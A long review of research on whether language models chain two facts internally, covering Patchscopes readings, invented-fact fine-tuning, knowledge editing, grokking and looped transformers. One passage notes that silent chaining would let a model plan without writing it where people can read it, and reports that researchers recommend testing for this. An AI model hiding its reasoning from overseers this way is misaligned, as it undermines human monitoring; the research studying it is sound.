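One is chance. Patchscopes can produce unrelated text when it reads an early layer, and Liu and colleagues note that this text may name a common city or country by chance. Looking for the first readable layer makes the problem worse, because one accidental match is enough. Biran and colleagues describe inserting each state into every layer of the model, with three attempts per layer. For a 32-layer model, that is 96 attempts per state. If each attempt had a 1% chance of naming the right country by accident, the country would seem readable in 62% of early states. Filtering the descriptions helps, but counting how often a wrong country appears is a more direct check.

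Another possibility is that the starting entity and the answer often occur together in text. The questions in this test had passed a check on the single facts, but that check doesn't remove such pairs. Ju and colleagues found many in a similar set of questions. An early "Tokyo" could reflect an association with the song, one that has little effect on the answer.

Comparing layers across two different words is still informative, because the last word can use only information from lower layers at earlier words. An answer present at the last word at layer 4 therefore can't depend on a bridge entity that first formed at an earlier word at layer 5. But the bridge entity may be present before Patchscopes can detect it. Even if the model recalled the answer first, it might still work it out in order afterward.

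Liu and colleagues tested whether early recall at the last word affects the answer by patching in states from their noise-corrupted runs. In GPT-J, changing the early layers at the last few words had more effect than changing them at the starting entity, particularly on longer questions. In Llama 3, it had much less effect. This fits poorly with their account, because Llama 3 is the model with the clear inversion, yet its early answer seems to matter less. GPT-J is better evidence for the account because its early states do affect the answer, even though its averages show no inversion.

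In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) combined readings with swaps in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model. They used the Dallas question and similar ones about cities in the US and abroad. For the US questions, they could read the state at the city's name from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. The choice of tool alone therefore changed where the first hop seemed to happen by about 15 layers. A wrong state, included as a control, never reached the top five words at the city's name.

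At the last word, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of the US questions. In 77% of the questions about other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier. When the researchers replaced the state or country at the city's name, the model gave the matching new capital in 92% of the US tests and 98% of the foreign ones. The model could therefore use the bridge entity in both cases, although the readings alone seem to show chaining for Dallas and a shortcut for foreign cities.

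This may be because the model wasn't using the bridge entity at the last word. Replacing Texas with California there made Gemma answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", and the same kind of swap produced the capital matching the swap in at most 8% of the US tests and 22% of the foreign ones. If the model works out the capital from the Texas at "Dallas", a second Texas could appear at "is" before or after "Austin" without affecting the answer. This would also explain why Ono appeared before Lennon at the last word in Biran and colleagues' results.

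These results favour the sequential account, with two reservations. The swaps made the new state four times as strong as the old one, which could have masked a direct link from the city to the state capital. Also, all the questions had two hops, whereas the average inversion in Llama 3 appeared only at four hops.

The last experiment in the table, which used names that never occur together, is the hardest to explain by recall-and-select. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) compared two kinds of small model. One kind did both lookups from the same item and combined the results. The other used the result of the first lookup to do the second. Both handled single lookups perfectly. On new two-hop questions with two possible answers, the first kind was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and the second kind was right 98% of the time.

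Large models can answer questions that leave them little to recall directly. Few texts are likely to connect Nikola Tesla's age at death, 86, with radon's atomic number, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions of this kind. Wide recall may still supply candidate answers, and it may determine the answer when the names are closely associated. But the model almost certainly needs the number 86 before it can get from Tesla to radon.

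## Can a model join facts it learned from separate documents?

A question that leads from Tesla's age to radon makes a shortcut unlikely but can't rule one out. Using invented facts comes closer to ruling one out. Researchers teach these facts to an already trained model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new texts. They can put the two facts in separate documents so that the model is never trained on a text that connects them.

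### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts about fictional characters. In one pair, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. A model that knows both facts should be able to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers wrote each question and answer in 30 wordings so that a model would learn the fact and not just one sentence. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data.

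For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. These examples demonstrated the task and encouraged the models to learn a general method. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the single facts, each in its own document. The test used the two-hop questions about those 243 pairs.

Llama 3 8B answered all the single-fact questions correctly and did well on the two-hop questions when it wrote out the steps. When it didn't write them out, it got no two-hop questions right. That is about chance, since a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time if the 243 answers are all different cities. The other three models also scored at chance.

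A score of zero could still hide some progress, for example if the model had moved Showing from 200th place among the cities to second. The researchers therefore also measured

loss = −log P(correct answer),

which falls as the model gives the right city more probability. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right cities stayed close to the loss on cities picked at random from the other questions. The models hadn't developed even a faint preference for the right answer.

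The order of the layers doesn't explain this failure. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would have the first fact below the second, as chaining requires, and the models would score around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the spouse facts into Llama's lower layers and the birthplace facts into higher ones, but the model still scored near chance. Rewarding the model for representing Hay at the words "Russ's spouse" didn't help either. It learned to do so for the pairs in training but not for new ones.

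Llama did answer some of the two-hop questions when both facts were in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that ordinary next-token training can link "Russ" directly to "Showing" because "Showing" comes after "Russ" in such a document. This shortcut would let Llama answer without chaining the facts, so its success is weak evidence of chaining. Llama also answered some questions correctly when the prompt supplied both facts.

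### One invented fact and one familiar fact

The original paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to answer two-hop questions without written steps, and it raised the possibility that this limit is fundamental. The researchers saw a benefit for safety, since a model that can't chain facts silently would have to write out its plans, where people can read them.

They later revised the paper, adding an experiment that changed its conclusion. In it, they invented only one of the two facts. They trained Llama 3 8B on the statement that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala. For the second fact, they relied on what the model had already learned about Scala, such as that Martin Odersky created it. They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, with a different topic for each set.

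Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the familiar ones. If it could join any two facts it recalled, it would answer 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the two-hop questions. It answered about 20%, a little under a third of that. Some answers are easier to guess than others, such as a release year compared with a creator, so there is no single chance rate. The researchers instead compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Favoring popular answers would lower both losses equally, but the loss on the right answers was clearly lower.

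No document had linked Nadia with Odersky, so this is much better evidence of chaining than a correct answer about Dallas. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a November 2026 paper by Zhiyun Shi, replicated the result, finding 17% for the same Llama model and 11% for a Qwen model.

The revised version no longer describes a curse and concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, though it leaves open how the ability grows with model size. It warns that tests with real facts may overstate the ability because models may use shortcuts, while tests with invented facts may understate it because the facts are taught in an artificial way. The researchers also backed away from claiming a safety benefit and recommended testing directly whether models can carry out harmful tasks without revealing them in writing. Gemini 3 Pro's scores in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent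 no-CoT reasoning* fit the revised conclusion much better than the original.

Both versions offer the same guess about why invented pairs fail. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches a model to produce the word "Hay", while learning Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond when it reads "Hay". To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, and nothing in the training makes the two representations match. Writing out the intermediate answer solves the problem because the model then reads the word it has just produced.

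### Clues scattered through the training data

Joining two learned facts is one kind of out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to work by Berglund and colleagues in 2023. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that replies in German. When they prompted a model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the descriptions were its only information about Pangolin.

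In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances and directions between various cities and an unnamed "City 12345". No single clue identified the city, but the models could then name it and answer questions about it. In another task, they trained models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could then describe the function in words or code.

This looks more impressive than connecting Russ with Showing, but the model may do the hard part during training and not when it answers. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated several of these experiments with Google's Gemma 3 12B and looked at what the fine-tuning had changed. In many cases it amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector *v*, to the output *h* of a single layer:

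h′ = h + v.

They also trained *v* by itself, without the fine-tuning, and added it wherever the code name appeared, which worked at least as well. They hypothesize that *v* pushes the model towards a concept it already has. If the city is Tokyo, training would gradually turn "City 12345" into another name for Tokyo, and the model could then answer a question about the city's country with an ordinary lookup.

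Two of their results complicate this account. The vectors they trained were not very similar to the difference between the model's states for the real name and for the code name, which was the obvious candidate. And when they fine-tuned all the layers in the usual way, Gemma almost always failed the city and function tests, so the account applies only to the more restricted training that worked.

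Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the Pangolin test. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then showed each model examples of one chatbot's behaviour, as if the model had written them, and asked for its name.

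After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It failed to identify the other two, and the vowel examples made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini identified none of them. The two models succeeded once in six attempts, with a name that GPT-4o already favoured.

A second experiment gives some further support. The researchers trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words that begin with vowels. A copy first trained on the description of Axolotl used such words 50% of the time after four stages, while a copy without that earlier training took seven stages to reach the same level.

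Imran and colleagues see two possible explanations. GPT-4o may chain facts, going from the German text to the description "replies in German" and from there to the name. Or training may have linked the name and the behaviour so closely that one activates the other. They point out that only chaining would let a model say whether its name is that of an amphibian, or which chatbot would not have written the replies. Their experiments didn't include either question.

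### How one mechanism can produce true and false links

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same kind of association produces both correct and false inferences. They fine-tuned five models of seven to nine billion parameters on facts about fictional people. For some people, the training data gave both a city and a language, such as that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. For others, it gave only the city, such as that Raul lives in Paris. They then tested whether the models would infer that Raul speaks French.

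The researchers repeated this with pairs that have no causal connection, such as the country where someone lives and the programming language they use. They also matched cities with the wrong spoken languages. In each case they measured where the expected answer ranked among ten candidates, counting from zero. A model that could identify the answer only as a language, and guessed among the five languages in the list, would give it an average rank of 2.

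With the true pairing of cities and languages, the five models' results were nearly perfect, averaging between 0.00 and 0.13. With the four artificial pairings, 17 of the 20 averages were below 2, so the models usually learned the arbitrary links too, though less reliably. About four people with both facts were enough to establish each link. The worst result, 4.55, came from Qwen-2-7B with the mismatched languages, perhaps because they conflicted with what it had already learned about the languages spoken in those cities.

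"Hallucination" is a harsh word for some of these answers. If everyone in the training data who lives in France and whose programming language is known uses Java, then Java is a sensible guess for Raul. The models may still be wrong to give a coincidence about as much weight as a real connection.

To explain the behaviour mathematically, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP. With its attention held fixed, the score of an answer *a* to a question about a subject *s* and a relation *r* is

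score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r),

where *W* is a table of learned numbers. This is addition of the same kind as in the invented scores for Austin. The relation "speaks" raises every language, and "Raul" has to raise French above the rest. But no training text gives Raul's language, so it isn't obvious why the entry for French and Raul should be anything but zero.

The reason is that a transformer stores the table, *W*, as the product of two matrices. Many tables fit the training data equally well, and Huang and colleagues proved that training two matrices favours tables with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns needed to build the table, so it is small when a few patterns are enough. If a single matrix held *W* directly, training would favour the table with the smallest sum of squared entries.

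A tiny invented table shows the difference:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. That leaves the model with no opinion about Raul's language. For a table of two rows and two columns, the square of the nuclear norm is

3 + x² + 2 × |x − 1|.

This equals 5 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 at x = 1, where Raul's column matches Alice's, so the preference for few patterns fills in the missing entry. The arithmetic is the same if "Java" replaces "French", because it doesn't depend on whether living in a place causes anything.

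In the full proof, the expected answer for someone like Raul beats every other answer by a margin of at least

min(√(m ÷ n), 1),

where, for each link, *m* people appear with both facts and *n* with only the first. The margin for people like Alice is at least 1. If one person in five appears with both facts, Raul's margin is at least √(1 ÷ 4) = 0.5. Even a single example gives a margin above zero, which helps to explain why the large models needed so few. When the researchers trained both versions of the small transformer, each fitted its training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gave the right answers for new people.

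The proof concerns a far simpler network than Llama. That network has learned that people with one property tend to have another, and it never retrieves Paris on the way to French, so it isn't chaining facts. This may also explain why a model can succeed with Raul and fail with Russ. The model can copy a pattern from other Parisians, but in the experiment with invented pairs nobody else is married to Hay, so it has no such pattern to copy.

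### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing, which Ju and colleagues used to look for stored links, can also test for chaining. If a model chains facts, editing one fact should change the indirect answers that depend on it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes one such test set, MQuAKE (2023), which replaces facts with false or updated ones and asks questions of two to four hops. Another, RippleEdits (2024), also checks that unrelated facts stay the same.

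*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates RippleEdits with the musician Prince. If an editor gives him a new sibling, the model should give that person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the label's founder. Its answer about Prince's mother should not change.

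The question about Paisley Park asks for the new sibling's name, which the edit has just trained the model to produce, but the question about the profession requires the model to use the new sibling as a bridge entity. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi found that 241 of 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE asked for the newly taught name. Models edited with plain fine-tuning correctly answered 81% to 89% of these questions, but only about 30% of those that used the new name as a bridge. An average over the whole set therefore makes edited models look much better at chaining than they are.

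Scoring can also overstate their success. *Uncovering Context Reliance* counts a success when the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, even if it would reply with something else.

A model might also fail because it could never chain those facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) guards against this by removing any question that its models couldn't answer before the edit. Shi instead measured how often each model answered the same questions with its original facts, and compared three ways of teaching the new ones: plain fine-tuning; CaKE, an earlier method that adds practice questions written by another language model; and LEGIBLE, Shi's own method.

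| Model | Original facts | Plain fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 42% | 78% |

The practice questions barely helped, so the models don't seem to lack a skill. The problem is how they represent the new fact. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. When asked for her country, the model answers "Japan". But in a two-hop question, its hidden state at "the country she is a citizen of" is often still closer to its representation of her old country. In one late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, that state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after plain fine-tuning.

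Shi then replaced this state with the one the original model has when it reads the new entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%, whichever of the earlier methods had taught the fact. The second lookup worked more often once it had the right input, which strongly supports Balesni and colleagues' guess that there was a mismatch.

LEGIBLE builds the repair into training. Alongside the usual loss, it minimises

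‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²,

where *h* is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and *e* is the original model's state after reading "This is about Japan". The training includes no two-hop questions. On the test with Nadia and Scala, LEGIBLE raised Llama's score from 17% to 49%, when 67% was the most it could reach even if the question named the real entity outright.

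The method worked beyond the phrases it trains on, doing just as well on the three quarters of questions that described the bridge entity in other words. The scoring was generous, since an answer counted if the right name appeared in reply to either of two forms of the question. When Shi also rejected any reply that named the old answer or the bridge entity, LEGIBLE's score fell to between 45% and 53%, still above the 30% to 37% that the models scored with their original facts. The method also damaged other knowledge, and the three smaller models kept only 46% to 66% of what they had known about other subjects of the same relation.

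Edits made with AlphaEdit, a method that writes a fact into the early layers handling the subject's name, can fail in another way. The edited models correctly answered 46% to 53% of the questions that used the new entity as a bridge. But they answered only 2% to 12% when the question described the edited subject without naming it, as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" describes Prince. The edit seems to take effect when the model reads the subject's name, but rarely when it has to infer the subject from a description.

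### Are fine-tuned facts a fair stand-in?

Balesni and colleagues argued at first that models learn facts in fine-tuning much as they do in pretraining. Their models had seen each fact in 30 wordings and could use it in written reasoning. Both kinds of training also lead to some of the same failures, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B.

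Shi's most direct test suggests the opposite. It used facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, so that no method could add information. When the model knew both single facts, it answered 75% of the two-hop questions. It answered 57% after plain fine-tuning on sentences that restated the first fact, and 89% after LEGIBLE training on the same sentences. So fine-tuning can make a familiar fact harder to chain, at least in this model. A failure to chain fine-tuned facts is therefore weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining. The gain from LEGIBLE also suggests that pretraining leaves some facts in a form that is hard to chain.

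Pretraining has an advantage with well-known entities. Scala appears in many documents, sometimes as the answer to an implied question and sometimes as the subject of further facts, while Hay appeared as an answer in one fact and as a subject in another. This difference could matter a lot if *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* is right that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to use it in latent two-hop answers, but only once if it can write out the steps. Models trained from scratch seem to face a similar requirement. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that such models can answer new two-hop questions only if their representation of the bridge entity as an answer matches their representation of it as a subject.

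Fine-tuned facts probably resemble obscure facts more than famous ones. A person who appears on two or three web pages is in much the same position as Hay. A model that can recite two facts about such a person may still be unable to combine them without writing them down.

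## What training makes chaining appear?

Researchers rarely see the training text of a commercial model. But if they train a small model from scratch on invented facts, they know every fact and every two-hop statement in its training text. If the model answers a two-hop question whose answer wasn't stated there, it hasn't memorised that answer, and if it fails, they can check what its training lacked. Because such models are tiny, they are better evidence of what training can produce than of what happens inside Claude or Gemini.

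### Chaining long after memorising

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this work in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, for a total of 40,000 facts. They set aside 5% of the facts to appear in training only on their own, and combined pairs of the other 38,000 into two-hop statements. Then they trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and 273,600 of the two-hop statements.

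After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training set but had answered no more than 9% of new two-hop questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and its score on new questions kept rising, reaching nearly 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Oddly, the model changes its method when it already gets every training example right. Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. A model that memorises everything stores 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items. A model that chains stores the 40,000 single facts plus a second copy of those it uses in the second hop, at most 78,000 items in total. It needs the second copy because it looks up the second fact in its upper layers, which can't use what the lower layers store. Training also included weight decay, a pressure towards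 smaller weights, which favours the method that stores less.

Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as did a higher ratio of two-hop statements to single facts, which makes memorising less efficient. A larger data set with the same ratio made no difference. With 18 two-hop statements per single fact, the model reached 97% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning its training set, so very long training isn't essential if each fact appears in enough combinations.

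After two million training steps, the model still scored zero on two-hop questions built from the facts that Wang and colleagues had set aside. The storage account predicts this, because nothing in training pushes the model to store a second copy of a fact in its upper layers if that fact never serves as a second hop.

Results from a different task support the same account. When the model had to compare two people's ages, it succeeded even with facts that had appeared only on their own in training. It could retrieve both ages in parallel in the same layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each. A similar mechanism may explain why large models add recalled numbers more easily than they chain facts.

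### Which of the two facts causes the failure?

In the questions that Wang and colleagues' model failed, each of the two facts had appeared in training only by itself, so the result couldn't show which fact caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced test questions that separate the effects of the two facts, and Zhang and colleagues used the same design in August 2026.

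Suppose the training text contains six single facts about invented people. Mara's teacher is Otto, Nils's teacher is Otto, and Dana's boss is Otto. Otto's spouse is Ines, his birthplace is Lima, and his instrument is the cello. The text also contains two two-hop statements. The spouse of Mara's teacher is Ines, and the birthplace of Dana's boss is Lima. Those statements give four of the facts compositional exposure. The other two, about Nils's teacher and Otto's instrument, appear only on their own.

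| New question | First fact | Second fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Mara's teacher | Exposed | Exposed | Succeeds after long training |
| Birthplace of Nils's teacher | Only alone | Exposed | Succeeds later still |
| Instrument of Mara's teacher | Exposed | Only alone | Fails |
| Instrument of Nils's teacher | Only alone | Only alone | Fails |

A real model would need thousands of facts to learn anything general, but the outcomes in the table match what Zhang and colleagues observed. Their model first memorised its training set, then learned to answer questions like the one in the top row, and later those like the one in the second row. Its accuracy on the other two types stayed near chance however long they trained it.

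So a model can know that Otto plays the cello and work out that Mara's teacher is Otto, yet fail to work out that Mara's teacher plays the cello, even when it can use Otto to reach Lima. The particular fact about Otto must have served as a second hop in training, and it isn't enough that other facts about him did.

Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question but left them in the first hop. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, while its other answers were no worse. The more often a fact had served as a second hop, the sooner the model learned to answer new questions that used it.

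Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for both the successes and the failures. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity is clearly present by layer 5. They replaced the internal state representing that entity with one produced by a different single fact about the same entity, for example using the Otto from "Nils's teacher" in place of the Otto from "Mara's teacher". Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong, so the model was representing the same entity differently depending on which fact led to it. Later the swap stopped affecting the answer, first for exposed facts and then for facts the model had seen only on their own. Scores on the first two types of question rose in the same order.

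The failures come from what the upper layers learn. When the model trains on "Otto's instrument is the cello", its lower layers can already find the cello, so the upper layers learn only to turn that internal state into the right output. They don't learn to look up the answer from Otto and "instrument". The question about Mara's teacher requires the upper layers to do that lookup, because the lower layers have already run by the time the model has identified Otto.

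Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. This is suggestive, but their next experiment is more convincing. They trained the upper layers further on the neglected single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Scores on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

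### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim and colleagues looked for the same limit in ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer, work city, one friend and one enemy. For some of these people, the training text contained only biographies made up of single facts. For the rest, it also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend.

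The researchers compared nine ways of adding to the training text. Only some of the sentences named the friend, and some versions used database-style triples instead of prose. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people without exposure.

| Two-hop statements in the training text | Two-hop score, exposed people | Two-hop score, people without exposure |
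|---|---|---|
| Prose that names the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Prose that leaves it out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds of prose | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in prose and triples | 76% | 1% |

In all nine conditions, the model correctly answered only 1% to 2% of two-hop questions about people without exposure. In some conditions it had forgotten many single facts about them, which alone would lower the score. But in the condition that produced 76%, it still correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about these people. If it could combine the facts it recalled, it would get about 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the two-hop questions right. A model with a Llama-style design gave similar results.

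Training on prose that names the bridge entity fails to teach latent chaining. After "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born on", the model can look up the date from the name it has just read, so it never has to look up a date for a friend it has only inferred. Most real text that connects two facts probably names the bridge entity too, which may make it poor training for latent chaining.

The 76% may overstate the model's ability to chain facts. The test questions were absent from its fine-tuning, but its earlier training text included two-hop statements about the same people, and it may have memorized some of them. Even for exposed people, its score on three-hop questions never rose above 2%. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the extra text taught the model associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable way of joining facts. Their design also can't show which fact caused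 the failures, because the friends and enemies of unexposed people were all unexposed too.

### Longer chains need many more examples

Yao and colleagues measured how many training examples a small GPT-2 model needs as chains get longer. On their larger data set, with 500 people and 20 relations, the model trained on 20,000 two-hop questions answered almost every new one. With the same number of three-hop questions, it answered only 2.5% of new ones. Learning three hops required ten times as many questions (200,000), and learning four required a hundred times as many (two million). On a smaller data set, the multiples were five and twenty.

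Questions with more hops need more training examples mainly because there are more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to choose two in order, 8,000 ways to choose three and 160,000 ways to choose four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places of a four-hop question, the original 20,000 examples were enough, although the model still had to join four facts.

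The model generalises to a larger share of the possible questions as hops are added, but the number of training questions also rises steeply. The 200,000 three-hop questions were a quarter of all those the data set allowed, while the two million four-hop questions were an eighth.

Teaching the model two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, reduced the examples it needed to twice the original number for three hops and five times for four. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. Ordinary training text is mixed in this way, and it can't contain many four-hop descriptions. A shortage of examples could therefore limit large models to chains of about the same length as a shortage of layers would.

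### Running the same layers again

If the trouble is that the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower ones, the obvious repair is to use the lower layers twice. Looped transformers do this. If *h* is the hidden state and *f* the repeated block of layers, each pass computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾).

Running four layers twice does as much computation as running eight separate layers once, with half the weights. The model can find Otto on the first pass and look up his instrument on the second, using a single stored copy of each fact.

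Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tried this on data like Wang and colleagues'. Models with four layers run once, or with eight separate layers, never learned to combine facts that had appeared only individually in training. A model with four layers run twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one with four layers run four times needed about 2,000. The models first memorised the training set, then learned to form new combinations of facts that had already appeared in combinations, and only then learned to combine facts that had appeared only individually.

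Zhang and colleagues got similar results by making the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. They also tried real facts from Wikidata in natural language:

| Model and data | Both facts exposed | First only alone | Second only alone | Both only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
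| GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Kohli and colleagues also found that a looped model given more passes at test time could follow chains longer than any in its training, although too many passes reduced its accuracy. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* reports that, in two of their models, the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. One model, with a four-layer block, reached 80% accuracy on six-hop questions at its fourth pass and on 12-hop questions at its sixth. It had trained on chains of up to 13 hops, so this result shows that it used its loops efficiently, not that it could follow chains longer than those in its training.

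Looping was not enough to solve a harder test in *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used two separate populations of 500 entities. The model saw two-hop statements about the first population but only single facts about the second. A plain looped model correctly answered 71% of new questions about the first population and 8% of those about the second.

Fu and colleagues read the hidden state after the first pass and found that the model gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 100% in both populations. But that state was rather unlike the representation the model uses when it reads the entity's name, so the second pass received the entity in a form it hadn't learned to use. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.33 for the first population and 0.27 for the second.

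Fu and colleagues then mixed the two forms between passes, without any further training:

h ← (1 − α) × h + α × e,

where *e* is the model's input representation of the most likely entity. With α = 0.1, the score on the second population rose from 8% to 26%, and with α around 0.5 it approached 100%. Shi's LEGIBLE method made much the same repair for fine-tuned facts. It is a strong result, because the intervention added no facts and no practice, and changed only the form in which the model passed on something it had already worked out. DiscoLoop, the design that gives the paper its name, builds the mixing into the network.

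### What ordinary training does to the gain

Many of these experiments, including those of Wang, Ye, Fu and their colleagues, trained a model to predict only the answer, which was the last word of each example. Commercial models are trained to predict every word. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) tested whether this difference matters. It used Fu and colleagues' two populations but presented the facts as short sentences.

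With these sentences, neither a plain looped model nor DiscoLoop answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second population correctly, however it was trained. So the earlier success depended partly on the format. The ratio of two-hop statements to single facts probably matters too. This training set had two two-hop statements per single fact about the first population, while Kohli and colleagues' had about seven per single fact overall.

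Zhang and Chen therefore designed new looped models, called Baton, which feed the bridge entity into the second pass as an input word. When they trained only on answers, two of the three versions ended at 96% to 100% accuracy on questions about the second population. When they trained on every word, one of those two versions never got beyond 1%. The other peaked at an average of 78% and then declined to an average of 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%.

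The losses came in the second hop. Late in training, the model still answered every single-fact question about the second population and, in nearly all runs, found the right bridge entity at least 86% of the time. Supplying the correct bridge entity raised the score by no more than 18 percentage points.

Next-token training also teaches the model to predict words that have nothing to do with the answer. After "Mara's teacher's", the next word could be "birthplace", "spouse" or "instrument", and the model learns which of these the training set happens to use. Zhang and Chen suspected that learning these arbitrary details was hurting the model's score. They replaced the actual next words with probabilities that favoured no entity over another, which raised the average peak to 93% but didn't stop the decline. When they also limited training on the two-hop sentences to the answer, the model kept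 a score of 99% to 100%. Predicting the rest of those sentences harms the second lookup, but they don't know why.

This result may not apply to commercial models. Baton is tiny, its sentences all follow one template, and it was trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times. A large model trains on far more varied text with much less repetition, and may never reach the stage where the decline begins. Still, a scheme that works when a model trains only on answers may not keep working under ordinary training.

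### Two hops at eight billion parameters

*Physics of Language Models* comes closer to ordinary training practice, with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text. In its two-hop test, the prompt gives birth years for three people. For a second group of three, it gives no years and only names, for each person, someone in the first group who shares their birth year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group.

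The eight-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The other models all stayed within five points of guessing. Every model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated the year directly, so the difficulty came from the extra hop.

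This test shows that a model can train on a trillion tokens of good web text and still barely be able to link two plain statements. Because the prompt supplies the facts, the test doesn't directly show where a model stores its facts or whether the upper layers have copies. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-hop question in the *ImplicitHop* test when the prompt supplied the facts. They evidently have the ability, but they are larger and have had further training of other kinds, so it is hard to say what produced it.

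### Why do large models succeed?

Commercial models answer many two-hop questions from memory, so either their training includes something the small models' training lacked, or they answer these questions in another way.

The simplest explanation is that training text often combines well-known facts with others, in phrases such as "the capital of his home state". In the small-model results, a fact needs only to have served as a second hop somewhere in training, not in the question being tested. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation well. Llama 3 8B failed when both facts were invented, as expected from the bottom row of the Otto table. It had some success when the second fact was familiar, which would make sense if pretraining had already used some of those facts as second hops.

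Greenblatt's questions are a harder case, since few texts use someone's age to identify radon. But texts that arrive at its atomic number in other ways may be enough. A nuclear physics exercise might ask a student to subtract two protons from radium's 88 and name the resulting element, which is practice at looking up an element by a number the text doesn't state. It's unclear whether such exercises are common enough to matter.

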